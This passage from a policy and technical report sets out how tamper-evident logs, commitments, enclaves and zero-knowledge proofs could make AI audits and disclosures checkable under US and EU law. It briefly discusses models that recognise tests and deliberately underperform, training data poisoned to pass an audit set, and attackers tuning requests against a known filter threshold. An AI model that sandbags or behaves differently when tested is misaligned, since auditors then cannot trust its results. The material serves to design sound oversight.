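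In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, then proves the model's score on those texts under its training objective. For the operations that the benchmarks cover, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. This is fast enough to be useful, but a score on a training objective does not show whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Testing for refusals requires generating whole answers and grading them.

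A developer who sees the audit questions before committing to a model can train it to pass the audit without performing well on similar questions. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) constructed misleading training data that produced a model scoring over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on new examples of the same kind. The proof was valid, and the model had in fact been trained on that data. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks. They recommend using test data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

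A developer has to run the model on the auditor's questions to construct a proof, so the developer eventually sees them and the auditor needs new ones for the next audit. An enclave can keep the questions secret so the auditor can reuse them, which matters when experts have spent months writing them.

| Method | Are the weights hidden from the auditor? | Are the questions hidden from the developer? | What readers must trust |
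|---|---|---|---|
| Test through the ordinary service | Yes | No | The developer's word about which model answered |
| Auditor runs the weights | No | Yes | The auditor |
| Enclave | Yes | Yes | The chipmaker, the host and the enclave's software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, though their arrangement may leak | Only until the developer has committed to the weights | The cryptography and the choice of questions |

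For a log like Model A's, an enclave on a neutral company's machines is the best choice when both sides have secrets. A zero-knowledge proof suits a short test with disposable questions, especially if readers distrust the enclave's hardware.

### Audrey Tang's proposal

In August 2026 Audrey Tang proposed a three-step way to make developers' safety reports checkable. Tang is Taiwan's former digital minister and helped set up the country's AI Evaluation Center. Tang was concerned that outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one they use, or that the published transcript is complete.

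Developers should include an identity hash in the name of every deployed model version. Anyone with access to the model could replay its answers exactly. The hash would be easy to add and would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4, provided that it covered the whole served system. Without attestation or a proof, the hash is only the developer's claim about which system is being served.

Rounding differences make exact replay harder, and in a mixture-of-experts model they can also change which parts of the network process a token. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI, lists the order of addition and this routing as obstacles, and mentions a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that overcomes such problems. Exact replay is therefore possible in principle, but a developer would have to run its service in a way designed for replay and record the random choices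 made in sampling. A replay also needs saved copies of any web pages the model read. For most large services today, a check that tolerates small rounding differences is more realistic.

**The evaluation could be recorded inside secure hardware**, with complete transcripts, digests of the inputs and an attestation. *Attestable Audits* and the Gemini test show that this works for small models. According to the workshop report, current secure hardware is generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A complete transcript of one run doesn't show how many other runs there were, so this step needs advance registration too.

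A third party could hold an exact copy of the model in escrow and release it once a condition fixed beforehand was met. Tang's example of such a condition is that public models already exceed the escrowed model on every risk that evaluators track. After the release, researchers could check the model's digest and repeat the tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model had produced particular outputs.

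This step would provide the best evidence of the three, since researchers could run tests that nobody had thought of at the time. It also has the most practical problems. The escrow holder would be an obvious target for thieves, and somebody would have to decide, against the developer's commercial interest, when the condition was met. The holder should compute the digest when the copy arrives, because otherwise a wrong or damaged deposit might go unnoticed for years. The deposit also has to include the prompts, filters and serving software, because nobody could repeat the audit in entry 6 with Model A's weights alone.

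### Wrong questions and models that recognise a test

A log can hold an accurate, complete and signed record of an audit that missed the danger. OpenAI's deployment tests missed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 because none of them measured it. Fresh questions do not help if they differ from the requests the model will receive in use. The guarantee that Luck and colleagues prove applies only to requests resembling those in the audit. The 5% in entry 6 therefore does not cover long conversations or requests in Croatian, so the entry lists what the auditor left out.

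A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. The model has to read the test questions even if the developer never sees them. If Model A recognised the auditor's requests as a test and refused more of them than usual, every digest in entry 6 would still match.

Auditors can make this less likely by using requests that resemble real ones and by comparing the results with behaviour in ordinary use. Access to the weights also helps, because an auditor can then examine the model's internal activations for signs that it treats tests differently. The auditor in entry 6 saw only the model's answers and could not do this, so the result of that audit is weaker evidence.

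The log makes such a failure easier to diagnose. Suppose users report many more harmful answers than the audit predicted. If the attestations match the audited configuration and the result has not changed since the auditor signed it, investigators can rule out a switched model and an edited score, then examine the audit's questions. They will need the full transcripts to do this, so the auditor should keep them and put their digest in the log entry.

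## Choosing what to publish, delay or withhold

The auditor of Model A can keep the test transcripts private and log only their digest. The developer faces a similar choice for every field of every entry. It has reason to be cautious, because it can publish a withheld field later but cannot remove a published one from an append-only log. But a company free to withhold anything will tend to withhold what embarrasses it, so outsiders need a rule they can hold it to.

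### Four questions for each field

The designer of a log can ask the same questions about every field:

1. Who needs it to detect a wrong? If nobody does, leave it out of the log.
2. Who could misuse it, and would they learn anything they could not easily find out already? If there is no realistic misuse, publish it now.
3. Does the harm fade? If a known date or event will end it, such as a repair, publish the field then and name the date or event in the entry.
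4. Would a narrower audience do? If the harm lasts, show the field only to the regulator and to vetted auditors, meaning outsiders whom the regulator has approved and who have agreed to keep it confidential. If nobody needs to read it unless a dispute arises, publish only a commitment.

Bad publicity does not count as misuse. The developer of Model A may not want to reveal that it launched a new prompt without testing it, but nobody can use that fact to attack the service.

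Anything the developer holds back still needs a commitment in the log on the same day. Without one, the developer could write a more flattering version before the release date. If the hidden value is short enough to guess, the commitment also needs random data mixed in.

Entry 3 records an increase in the filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. Users and regulators need to know that the filter now lets more through. Auditors need both numbers to repeat their tests under the old and new settings. An attacker could misuse the numbers while the filter is in service. The solution is to split the field so that the public entry records that the filter was loosened, and only the auditors and the regulator see the thresholds.

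The table applies the questions to eleven fields. It is a synthesis, and no law or standard divides the fields in exactly this way.

| Field | Who needs it | Who could misuse it | Does the harm fade? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Users and auditors matching an answer or test to a version | Rivals, slightly | On release | Public now |
| Digest | Anyone checking a file, an attestation or a proof | Almost nobody | Not applicable | Public now |
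| Component changed | Monitors deciding whether a test is out of date | Attackers, while a security fix is still spreading | Within days | Public now |
| Reason | Monitors comparing the aim with the effect | Attackers, if it describes a weakness | After the repair | One line public now, sensitive details public later |
| System prompt (disputed) | Users and researchers | Attackers and rivals | Partly | Public now, except passages on detecting abuse |
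| Test names and scores | Users, customers and other testers | Developers who would train on the questions | When the auditor retires the test | Names and scores public now, questions commitment only |
| Safety-filter settings (disputed) | Auditors | Attackers | When a new filter replaces the old one | Direction of change public now, values for regulator and vetted auditors only |
| Training compute (disputed) | Anyone checking whether a law applies | Rivals | Over a year or two | Range public now, exact figure public later |
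| Data sources (disputed) | Authors, people whose data it contains, testers | Rivals, and people who would plant false material | Slowly | Summary public now, full list commitment only |
| Auditor's name (disputed for individuals) | Readers judging independence | People who would harass the staff | No | Organisation public now, staff for regulator and vetted auditors only |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Regulator and auditors | Attackers | Usually after the repair | Regulator and vetted auditors only, then public later |

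### The disputed rows

A published system prompt lets users compare a model's instructions with its answers. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after an unauthorised change to them, and Anthropic publishes updates to its own system prompts. Attackers can learn from a published prompt which requests get special treatment, and rivals can learn which products are coming. But users can often get a model to recite its prompt, so secrecy gives little protection against people who try to extract it. The developer should publish the prompt and withhold only the passages that explain how the system recognises abuse. Companies that build products on Model A write their own prompts, which should stay out of the developer's log.

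It makes sense to reserve the filter threshold of 0.60 for auditors, because ordinary readers would gain almost nothing from it. An attacker who had obtained or rebuilt the classifier that produces the scores could use the threshold to rework a dangerous request in private until it scored 0.59, and the developer would see no suspicious traffic. An attacker without the classifier would gain little from the number, since anyone can already find the boundary roughly by sending many requests and noting which ones the filter blocks.

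Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is sensitive because rivals can combine it with test scores to estimate how efficient a developer's methods are. One reason to disclose it is that American state laws on frontier AI apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so an outsider who does not know the figure cannot tell whether a developer is exempt. California's law directs a state department to consider, when recommending changes to the definitions, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Publishing a range, such as "between 10^26 and 10^27", lets outsiders tell whether a model is over the threshold and reveals much less to rivals.

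Developers disclose less about their data sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores Anthropic's disclosures about its Claude 4 models. Anthropic earned 3 points on the first 18 questions, which all concern training data. In 11 of those 18 answers, it called information proprietary, including the data's size and mix of languages. On licensed data, it added that naming the sources would not necessarily make development more responsible.

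That last argument is partly right, since a list of publishers would not show whether a model is safe. But authors need to know whether a developer used their work, and testers need to know whether their questions were in the training data. A commitment to the full list serves both if the developer has to open it to a court or an auditor in response to a specific complaint. California already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, and to do so again when they release a substantial modification, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

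Readers need the name of the auditing organisation to judge its independence. They gain less from the names of its employees, whom angry users or investors could harass. The argument for naming employees is that a professional who signs a bad report should have to answer for it. Illinois takes this view and requires each audit report to list the staff involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. The organisation's signature is enough for a log entry that nobody can delete, provided the regulator knows who did the work.

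### Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet

In the outside audit in entry 6, the model gave harmful answers to 25 of 500 requests. The 5% failure rate can be public, but each of those 25 requests is a working attack until the developer fixes the problem. The auditor should therefore give them to the developer and the regulator, and publish a commitment to the list, not the list itself.

Companies already have private channels for such reports. Anthropic's transparency page lists a form for security flaws, programmes that pay people who find weaknesses in its classifiers, and an email address for reporting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A report sent this way leaves no public record, so only the company can prove when it learned of the problem.

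A log can record when a developer learned of a flaw without revealing the flaw. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak of Model A on 12 May. The developer logs a cryptographic commitment to the report that day and gives the regulator the text. If the same jailbreak causes harm in July, the developer cannot claim that it had only just found out. The entry also needs a deadline for disclosure. Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish its server software, and a similar limit would suit most repairs. Any extension that the regulator allows would need a new entry.

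Some weaknesses can still be exploited after their deadline has passed. Nobody can repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that works on Model A may also work on other companies' models, so publishing it after Model A's repair could harm those companies' users. Model A's developer should warn the other companies privately before the jailbreak's text becomes public. According to Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced plans in 2026 to share information with organisations outside its membership. This would make such warnings easier.

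### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have adopted very similar laws for frontier models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026.

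*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

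The statute does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change counts. If Model A were large enough to qualify, its launch would need a report. The looser filter, the new prompt and the rollback probably would not, because the law refers to modified versions of a model and these changes did not alter the weights. The compressed weights in entry 4 might or might not need one. A developer might therefore comply fully with one report for the seven weeks in which the log gained eight entries.

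SB 53 permits redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These requirements resemble the rule that withheld fields need a commitment, but SB 53 doesn't require one. If a developer published a redacted document in 2026 and a court asked for the original in 2029, nobody outside the company could tell whether the redacted text had been changed. Logging a digest of the full document on the day of publication would take almost no extra work and would let the court check the original against it.

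The law also provides for confidential reporting. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals for incidents, so readers will not be able to connect an incident with a particular model version.

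The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's rules on reports and redactions almost word for word. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and requires a new state office to publish a list of registered large developers. The office may also consider additional publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. New York perhaps has the easiest legal route to a public log, because the office might be able to require one without a new statute.

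Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

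The auditor is entitled to see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, but the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may forbid notes and copies. This is workable for vetted access, but an auditor that cannot keep copies will struggle to defend its findings years later. Letting the auditor compute and log a digest of each document it read would help without exposing the contents.

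The act entitles state officials to the redacted audit report, so an Illinois auditor may see more than the regulator does. It also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which would make them easy to copy into a log.

| Field | Treatment in the three state laws |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Release date public for new and substantially modified models |
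| Digest | Not required |
| Component changed and reason | Not required for models; a material change to a large developer's safety framework needs a published justification within 30 days |
| System prompt | Not required |
| Test names and scores | Large developers publish summaries of risk assessments and results |
| Safety-filter settings | Large developers describe their general approach to safeguards; settings not required |
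| Training compute | Determines who is covered, but the public report need not state it |
| Data sources | Not required by these laws; California has a separate law |
| Auditor's name | All three require the extent of outside evaluation; Illinois requires names in the audit report |
| Unpatched weaknesses | No general duty to publish; serious incidents go to the state in confidence |

None of the three laws requires a tamper-evident log, but they prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A dated copy of each statement is therefore useful to a prosecutor.

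Critics doubt that California can enforce SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable, describing the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving government the power to check. That approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). But *Trust but Verify* says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

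The critics are right that California's SB 53 does not require routine checks, although an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a committee analysis for the State Assembly. Illinois has filled part of the gap. Its auditors will examine whether developers followed the law and their own frameworks, which is different from testing whether a model is safe.

Congress could still override the states. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts so far have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The pending FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November 2026 one of its sponsors proposed letting more protective state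 laws stand. A state that wanted to require a public log would probably need that version to pass.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union sends more information to regulators and less to the public. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it fill in a form covering matters such as release dates, training data and computing power, keep it up to date, and retain old versions for ten years. The form separates what the EU's AI Office and national authorities may request from what companies building on the model should receive. The four placements leave out these business customers. They need more information than the public does, because a change in the model can break their products, and a contract can bind them to keep that information secret.

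The form also calls for evidence of a model's authenticity, where available. For a model that the developer distributes as a file, the example given is a secure hash, or digest, of the model. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the example is the service's web address, which stays the same when the model changes.

Signatories send the AI Office detailed safety reports on the most capable models. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove details that would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets. The AI Act requires more disclosure about data sources than the American frontier laws do. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, and the official template includes the names of large public datasets and the web domains from which they took the most material.

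The AI Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Entries about many systems for biometrics, law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Secrecy can protect a police investigation, but the people whom such a system wrongly flags most need to know it exists. Applying the four questions would usually make the system's name, its purpose and the authority using it public, and restrict only operational details.

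A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Neither the code nor the rules for the database requires a tamper-evident log. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it does not require companies to publish these internal operating records or chain them by digest.

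### How disclosure has worked in practice

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, one measure of voluntary disclosure, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index introduced new questions. Companies in the index were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. Of the companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, fewer than half documented changes in how existing models behave.

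Even a company that publishes a lot can change its disclosures without readers noticing. In August 2025, Anthropic's transparency page said outside testers used its models with "zero data retention" settings, which prevent the company from storing their questions. By July 2026, the page said they used these settings "when eligible". Testers who need to keep their questions secret would want to know about that change.

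The page's summary of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy changed too. In 2025 the capability thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous AI research. In 2026 they covered chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A separate framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 and similar rules, still covers radiological and nuclear threats. The changes may all be sensible, and the page gives the date of its latest update, but a reader has to compare both copies to find what changed. A log of page digests would prove that an old copy was genuine.

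Companies can also remove details without blacking anything out, as Anthropic did when it deleted the methods of Claude Fable's hidden safeguard from the system card. The state laws require a developer to justify redactions in a document it publishes, but do not specify whether deleting a detail after publication counts as a redaction. A log should therefore record any removal as a new entry that gives the reason.

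New York City's experience with hiring software shows the risk of letting companies decide whether a duty applies to them. Under a law enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must obtain a yearly bias audit and post a summary online. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the tools.

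This does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer may have no audit on its website because it uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or ignores the law. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer broke the law. Employers also had a reason to interpret the law narrowly, since a published audit that shows bias could help people sue them.

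Frontier developers have similar discretion over what counts as a substantial modification. A log can reduce this ambiguity if developers must record each decision not to report, along with the reason. Entry 5 of Model A's log would then have one more field: "Public report: none, because only the system prompt changed". The developer would have signed that reason, and a regulator who disagreed could challenge it.

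## Withholding details while keeping them checkable

Publishing the digest of a withheld value commits the developer to that value, but it can also reveal the value if it is short. Suppose an auditor scores Model A between 0.0 and 100.0, and the developer withholds the score until it has repaired a weakness, logging only the digest of the record that contains the score. With one decimal place there are 1,001 possible scores, so anyone who knows the rest of the record can use a laptop to compute the digest for each score and find the match in a fraction of a second. The filter threshold in entry 3 would be even easier to find, because there are only 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00.

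### Salts, hiding and binding

The solution is to mix in a *salt*, a random number that the developer keeps secret until it opens the commitment:

`C = Hash( salt ‖ value )`

To open the commitment, the developer publishes the salt and the value, and anyone can then recompute C. Before that, someone testing the guess "94.0" would have to try it with every possible salt. A 128-bit salt has 2^128 possible values, and a machine computing a trillion digests a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A large quantum computer could in theory search them in about 2^64 steps, so a 256-bit salt, which is only 16 bytes longer, is a better choice for a secret that has to last for decades.

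A commitment must be *hiding*, meaning nobody can learn the value from C before the developer opens it, and *binding*, meaning the developer cannot open C to a different value. An unsalted digest of a score is binding but not hiding. Careless formatting can break the binding. For example, if the rules do not fix the length of the salt, a developer that used a salt ending in 9 and a score of 1.0 could later present the salt without its final 9 and a score of 91.0, because the joined text is the same.

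C has the same length whether it covers a number or a book, so it does not reveal the size of the hidden data. But the log still shows that the commitment exists, when the developer logged it and usually what it concerns. An attacker who sees that a commitment to a jailbreak report was logged on 12 May knows that Model A probably has an unfixed weakness. The developer could hide the timing by logging one commitment every day, real or dummy, as long as it later opens the dummies too.

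### Opening a commitment on a set date

The simplest method is to promise to open the commitment by a certain date. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for security flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead lists the digests of 15 documents, each a report on a flaw or a working attack. Anthropic promised to replace each digest with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

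The post does not give the date Anthropic reported each flaw, so an outsider cannot tell when a digest is overdue. Anthropic's copy of the post from July still showed all 15 digests, and it is unclear whether the company has opened them since. A commitment in a log should include its deadline as a calendar date.

There is better evidence about a larger collection, which Anthropic calls its disclosure ledger and publishes on a website that launched on 22 May. Coopersmith (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects at launch. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and listed 7,349 digests in the ledger, some for flaws it had yet to report. It has opened a small part of the digests. The site's list of public records in CVE, the standard catalogue of software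 vulnerabilities, covers about 90 opened findings.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how Anthropic discloses each entry in stages. At first the entry shows only a digest and a date. Once Anthropic has sent its report to the maintainers, the entry also shows the severity and the date of discovery. After the repair deadline, Anthropic publishes the project's name, the type of bug and the full record, which anyone can hash and compare with the original digest. The rules specify the record's format, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces, so that everyone hashes the same text.

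One opened entry, for a flaw in the cryptography library Botan, shows why outsiders need their own evidence of the date. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) gives the commitment date as 28 March, the day after Anthropic told the maintainer. But the record behind the digest contains a creation time of 14 May, so Anthropic could not have computed that digest in March without predicting the creation time to the second. Botan's maintainer had released a repair on 6 April. The digest therefore does not prove that Anthropic knew of the flaw before the repair, although the maintainer could confirm that it did. Anthropic states on the site that its commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the digests. If it had submitted a digest to a log with witnesses in March, nobody would have had to rely on those records for the date.

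The security company VulnCheck criticised Anthropic for not updating the ledger in its first three weeks. It also found that some bugs were fixed before Anthropic reported them to the maintainers, perhaps because someone else had already found them. Anthropic promises never to remove a digest, but outsiders can check this only if they keep copies of the ledger.

Anthropic does not list a salt among the fields of its records. The omission probably does little harm because each record contains a long technical description that would be very hard to guess, but the same format would be unsafe for a test score, which is easy to guess. Anthropic publishes the severity of a flaw well before it opens the record. Because one digest covers the whole record, nobody can check that severity against the digest until Anthropic opens the record.

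### Opening one field at a time

The developer can avoid this problem by making a separate commitment to each field and combining them into one digest. Entry 6 of Model A's log, the outside audit, has 12 fields above the signature:

```
field:  C(j) = Hash( salt(j) ‖ name(j) ‖ value(j) )
entry:  E    = Hash( C(1) ‖ C(2) ‖ … ‖ C(12) )
```

The auditor signs E, and the log stores E with the signature. Suppose all 12 fields were private and a second auditor wanted to see field 8, which records who paid for the test. The developer would send that field's salt, name and value, along with the other 11 commitments, which take up 352 bytes. The second auditor would compute C(8) and then E, and compare the result with the log, without seeing the other fields.

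Each field needs its own salt. If all 12 fields shared one salt, the second auditor would learn it from field 8 and could then guess the values of short fields, such as the number of other runs. Including the field's name stops the developer from presenting the value of one field as the value of another.

The number of commitments reveals how many fields an entry has, so every audit entry should use the same list of fields, with "none" where a field does not apply. Once a field has been opened to the second auditor, only a confidentiality agreement can prevent that auditor from giving the salt and value to a newspaper, which could then prove to its readers that the value was genuine.

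This method would suit the records that Bicakci designed for AI-assisted grant scoring. The agency must hide its scoring rules from applicants, who could tailor their proposals to them, but an appeal board may need to check which rules the agency used. The agency could open the field that records the rules to the board alone.

### Hiding which names are in an index

Field commitments hide values, but a developer may also need to hide which names are in its log. For example, it may want to prove that the log has no entry about a certain model without revealing the names of its unreleased models. An ordinary log cannot prove that an entry is absent, but the developer can use an index that gives every possible name exactly one place, and show that the model's place is empty. If the place is simply the digest of the name, though, anyone who sees which places are occupied can check whether a guessed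 name is in the index by computing its digest.

A *verifiable random function* prevents this. It turns each name into one random-looking output that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the holder can prove to anyone that the output is correct. Meiklejohn and colleagues use the following version:

```
public key:  P = g^k
output:      y = h^k
proof:       s = H( name, g^r, h^r )  and  t = r − k·s
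check:       s = H( name, g^t · P^s, h^t · y^s )
```

Here k is the secret key, r is a fresh random number, g is a fixed public value, h is a value computed from the name, and H is a hash function. The arithmetic is done in a setting where nobody can feasibly compute k from g^k. The check succeeds for a correctly computed output because g^t · P^s = g^(r − ks) · g^(ks) = g^r, and the same reasoning applies to h.

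Implementations should also include y and P in the hash, as the internet standard for these functions does. The printed formula leaves them out, so a dishonest key holder could use different values of r for g and h, compute s, and then solve for a false y that passes the check. One name would then have two valid places in the index, and the holder could point to the empty one.

WhatsApp uses a similar index for its users' encryption keys. According to Meunier and Galicer, Cloudflare checks that each new version of the index correctly extends the last, although it sees only hashed data and no phone numbers. The checks take longer when a version contains more changes, so Cloudflare can still tell roughly how many keys WhatsApp has added or replaced, and when.

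An index could also list corrections to a log. If entry 2's place in that index is empty, a user's software has a short proof that nobody has corrected the score, provided that monitors check the index against the log.

### Proving what was in the training data

A trainer that has committed to its data may want to answer an author's question about one work without opening the whole list. Meiklejohn and colleagues combine salts with a verifiable random function to make this possible:

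1. For each item, the trainer computes the function's output and hashes it to get the item's place in an index.
2. The trainer draws a fresh salt for the item and stores the digest of the item and salt at that place.
3. It builds a Merkle tree over the places and publishes the root together with the function's public key.

When someone asks about an item, the trainer proves which place belongs to it and supplies the digests that connect that place to the root. The item was in the committed data if the place is occupied, and was not if it is empty. A proof may have to include digests from neighbouring places, but their salts prevent anyone from guessing the items behind them.

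Meiklejohn and colleagues timed this with Parakeet, existing software for large directories of keys. Committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and proving or checking the presence of one item took tens of microseconds. They could not test larger sets in memory, but expect that storing the index on disk would allow billions or tens of billions of items. The scheme should therefore be practical for large collections, and it is also useful for small ones. For example, someone who adapts a model to a visual style with a few hundred images could prove that a particular copyrighted image was not among them, and leave questions about the original model to its developer.

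The index matches items exactly, so an empty place proves only that one exact version of a text is absent. A copy of a novel with one comma changed is a different item. Before committing, trainers should convert text to a standard form and split it into short passages, and they should publish their rules for both steps. Otherwise a trainer could truthfully prove that it did not use a particular file even though it used another copy of the same book.

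The answers also leak information. The length of a proof suggests roughly how many items the index contains, and anyone allowed to ask freely could check whether a particular person's medical letter was in the data. A trainer may therefore need to restrict who can ask, but it can then turn away the authors with the strongest complaints. A court or regulator should decide which questions the trainer must answer.

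The greatest weakness is that a trainer can commit to one data set and train on another. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest three remedies. The trainer could show everything to a trusted party, such as a regulator, who checks the training record. It could publish a zero-knowledge proof of the training, but no such system is yet practical for large models. Or it could train the model inside secure hardware that computes the commitment itself. Until a trainer does one of these, a proof that a book is absent from the index is only indirect evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

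### Proving a statement about a hidden result

A developer may want to show that an audit went well without revealing the exact result. If it logs a salted commitment to the 500 graded answers from a new audit, it can then publish a zero-knowledge proof that the failure rate was below 2%. To do this, it would write a program that takes the graded answers and the salt as private input, checks them against the commitment in the log, counts the harmful answers, and outputs only whether there were fewer than 10. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine can run the program and prove that it produced that output. The developer could not honestly prove the same claim about entry 6, where 25 answers were harmful.

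The proof reveals that the count is between 0 and 9. Further proofs narrow the range, and nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find any count from 0 to 500. If a developer proves "below 2%" but declines to prove "below 1%", readers will suspect that the rate is at least 1%. The advance entry for the test should therefore also specify the statement to be proved.

Readers also have to trust the program behind a proof. In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its claim that it had found ways for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption with far fewer resources. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the proof let others verify the claim without learning the details of the attack. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits, the company behind one of the WhatsApp reviews, published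 a forged proof that Google's checking software accepted. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the forgery appeared to beat Google's results on every measure and reported zero operations of the most resource-intensive type. The cryptography worked correctly, but Google's program for counting the resources used had bugs that certain inputs could exploit. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

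A program that counts harmful answers could have a similar bug. If it skipped answers with formatting errors, a developer could add such errors to the most harmful answers and get a valid proof of a false result. The developer should publish the program, log its digest and have an outsider review it. The developer should also keep the graded answers and salt so that it can repeat the proof if somebody finds a bug.

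Even a sound proof may not protect a secret for long. Craig Gidney, who found the improvement at Google, had not expected the details to stay hidden for a year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he congratulates a researcher in France who matched the results in about two months, using ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. He argues that publishing such a proof attracts attention, reveals that a solution exists, and lets criminals or governments identify whom to threaten for it. He now thinks researchers should publish openly.

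His argument is weaker for audit results than for research discoveries, because outsiders cannot work out an audit score by thinking harder, and they already know that the auditor and the developer have it. It is stronger for a jailbreak, because attackers who see a proof that one exists learn that their search can succeed. For unfixed weaknesses, a plain commitment with a vague description and a short deadline is safer than a detailed proof.

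### Lost salts, refusals and false commitments

If the developer loses the salt, it can no longer open even an honest commitment, because nobody can recompute the digest from the value alone. On the day of the commitment, the developer should give a copy of the salt and value to a regulator or an escrow company, which could also hold a copy of the model. That party should recompute the digest before it signs a receipt. The log's rules should treat a lost salt like a refusal to open, because otherwise developers will tend to lose salts, or claim to have lost them, when the committed values would embarrass them.

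Cryptography cannot force a developer to open an ordinary commitment. If an escrow company holds the salt, it can publish the value at the deadline without asking the developer. Alternatively, the developer can use timed-release encryption, in which a group of independent servers publishes a new key at fixed times. The developer encrypts the salt and value so that only the key due on the opening date can unlock them. If enough of the servers collude, they can read the value early, and if the group shuts down, nobody can read it. Nobody can tell before the opening date whether the developer encrypted the right document, so the log also needs a penalty for late or unusable openings. For example, apps could stop displaying Model A's audit label until the developer complies.

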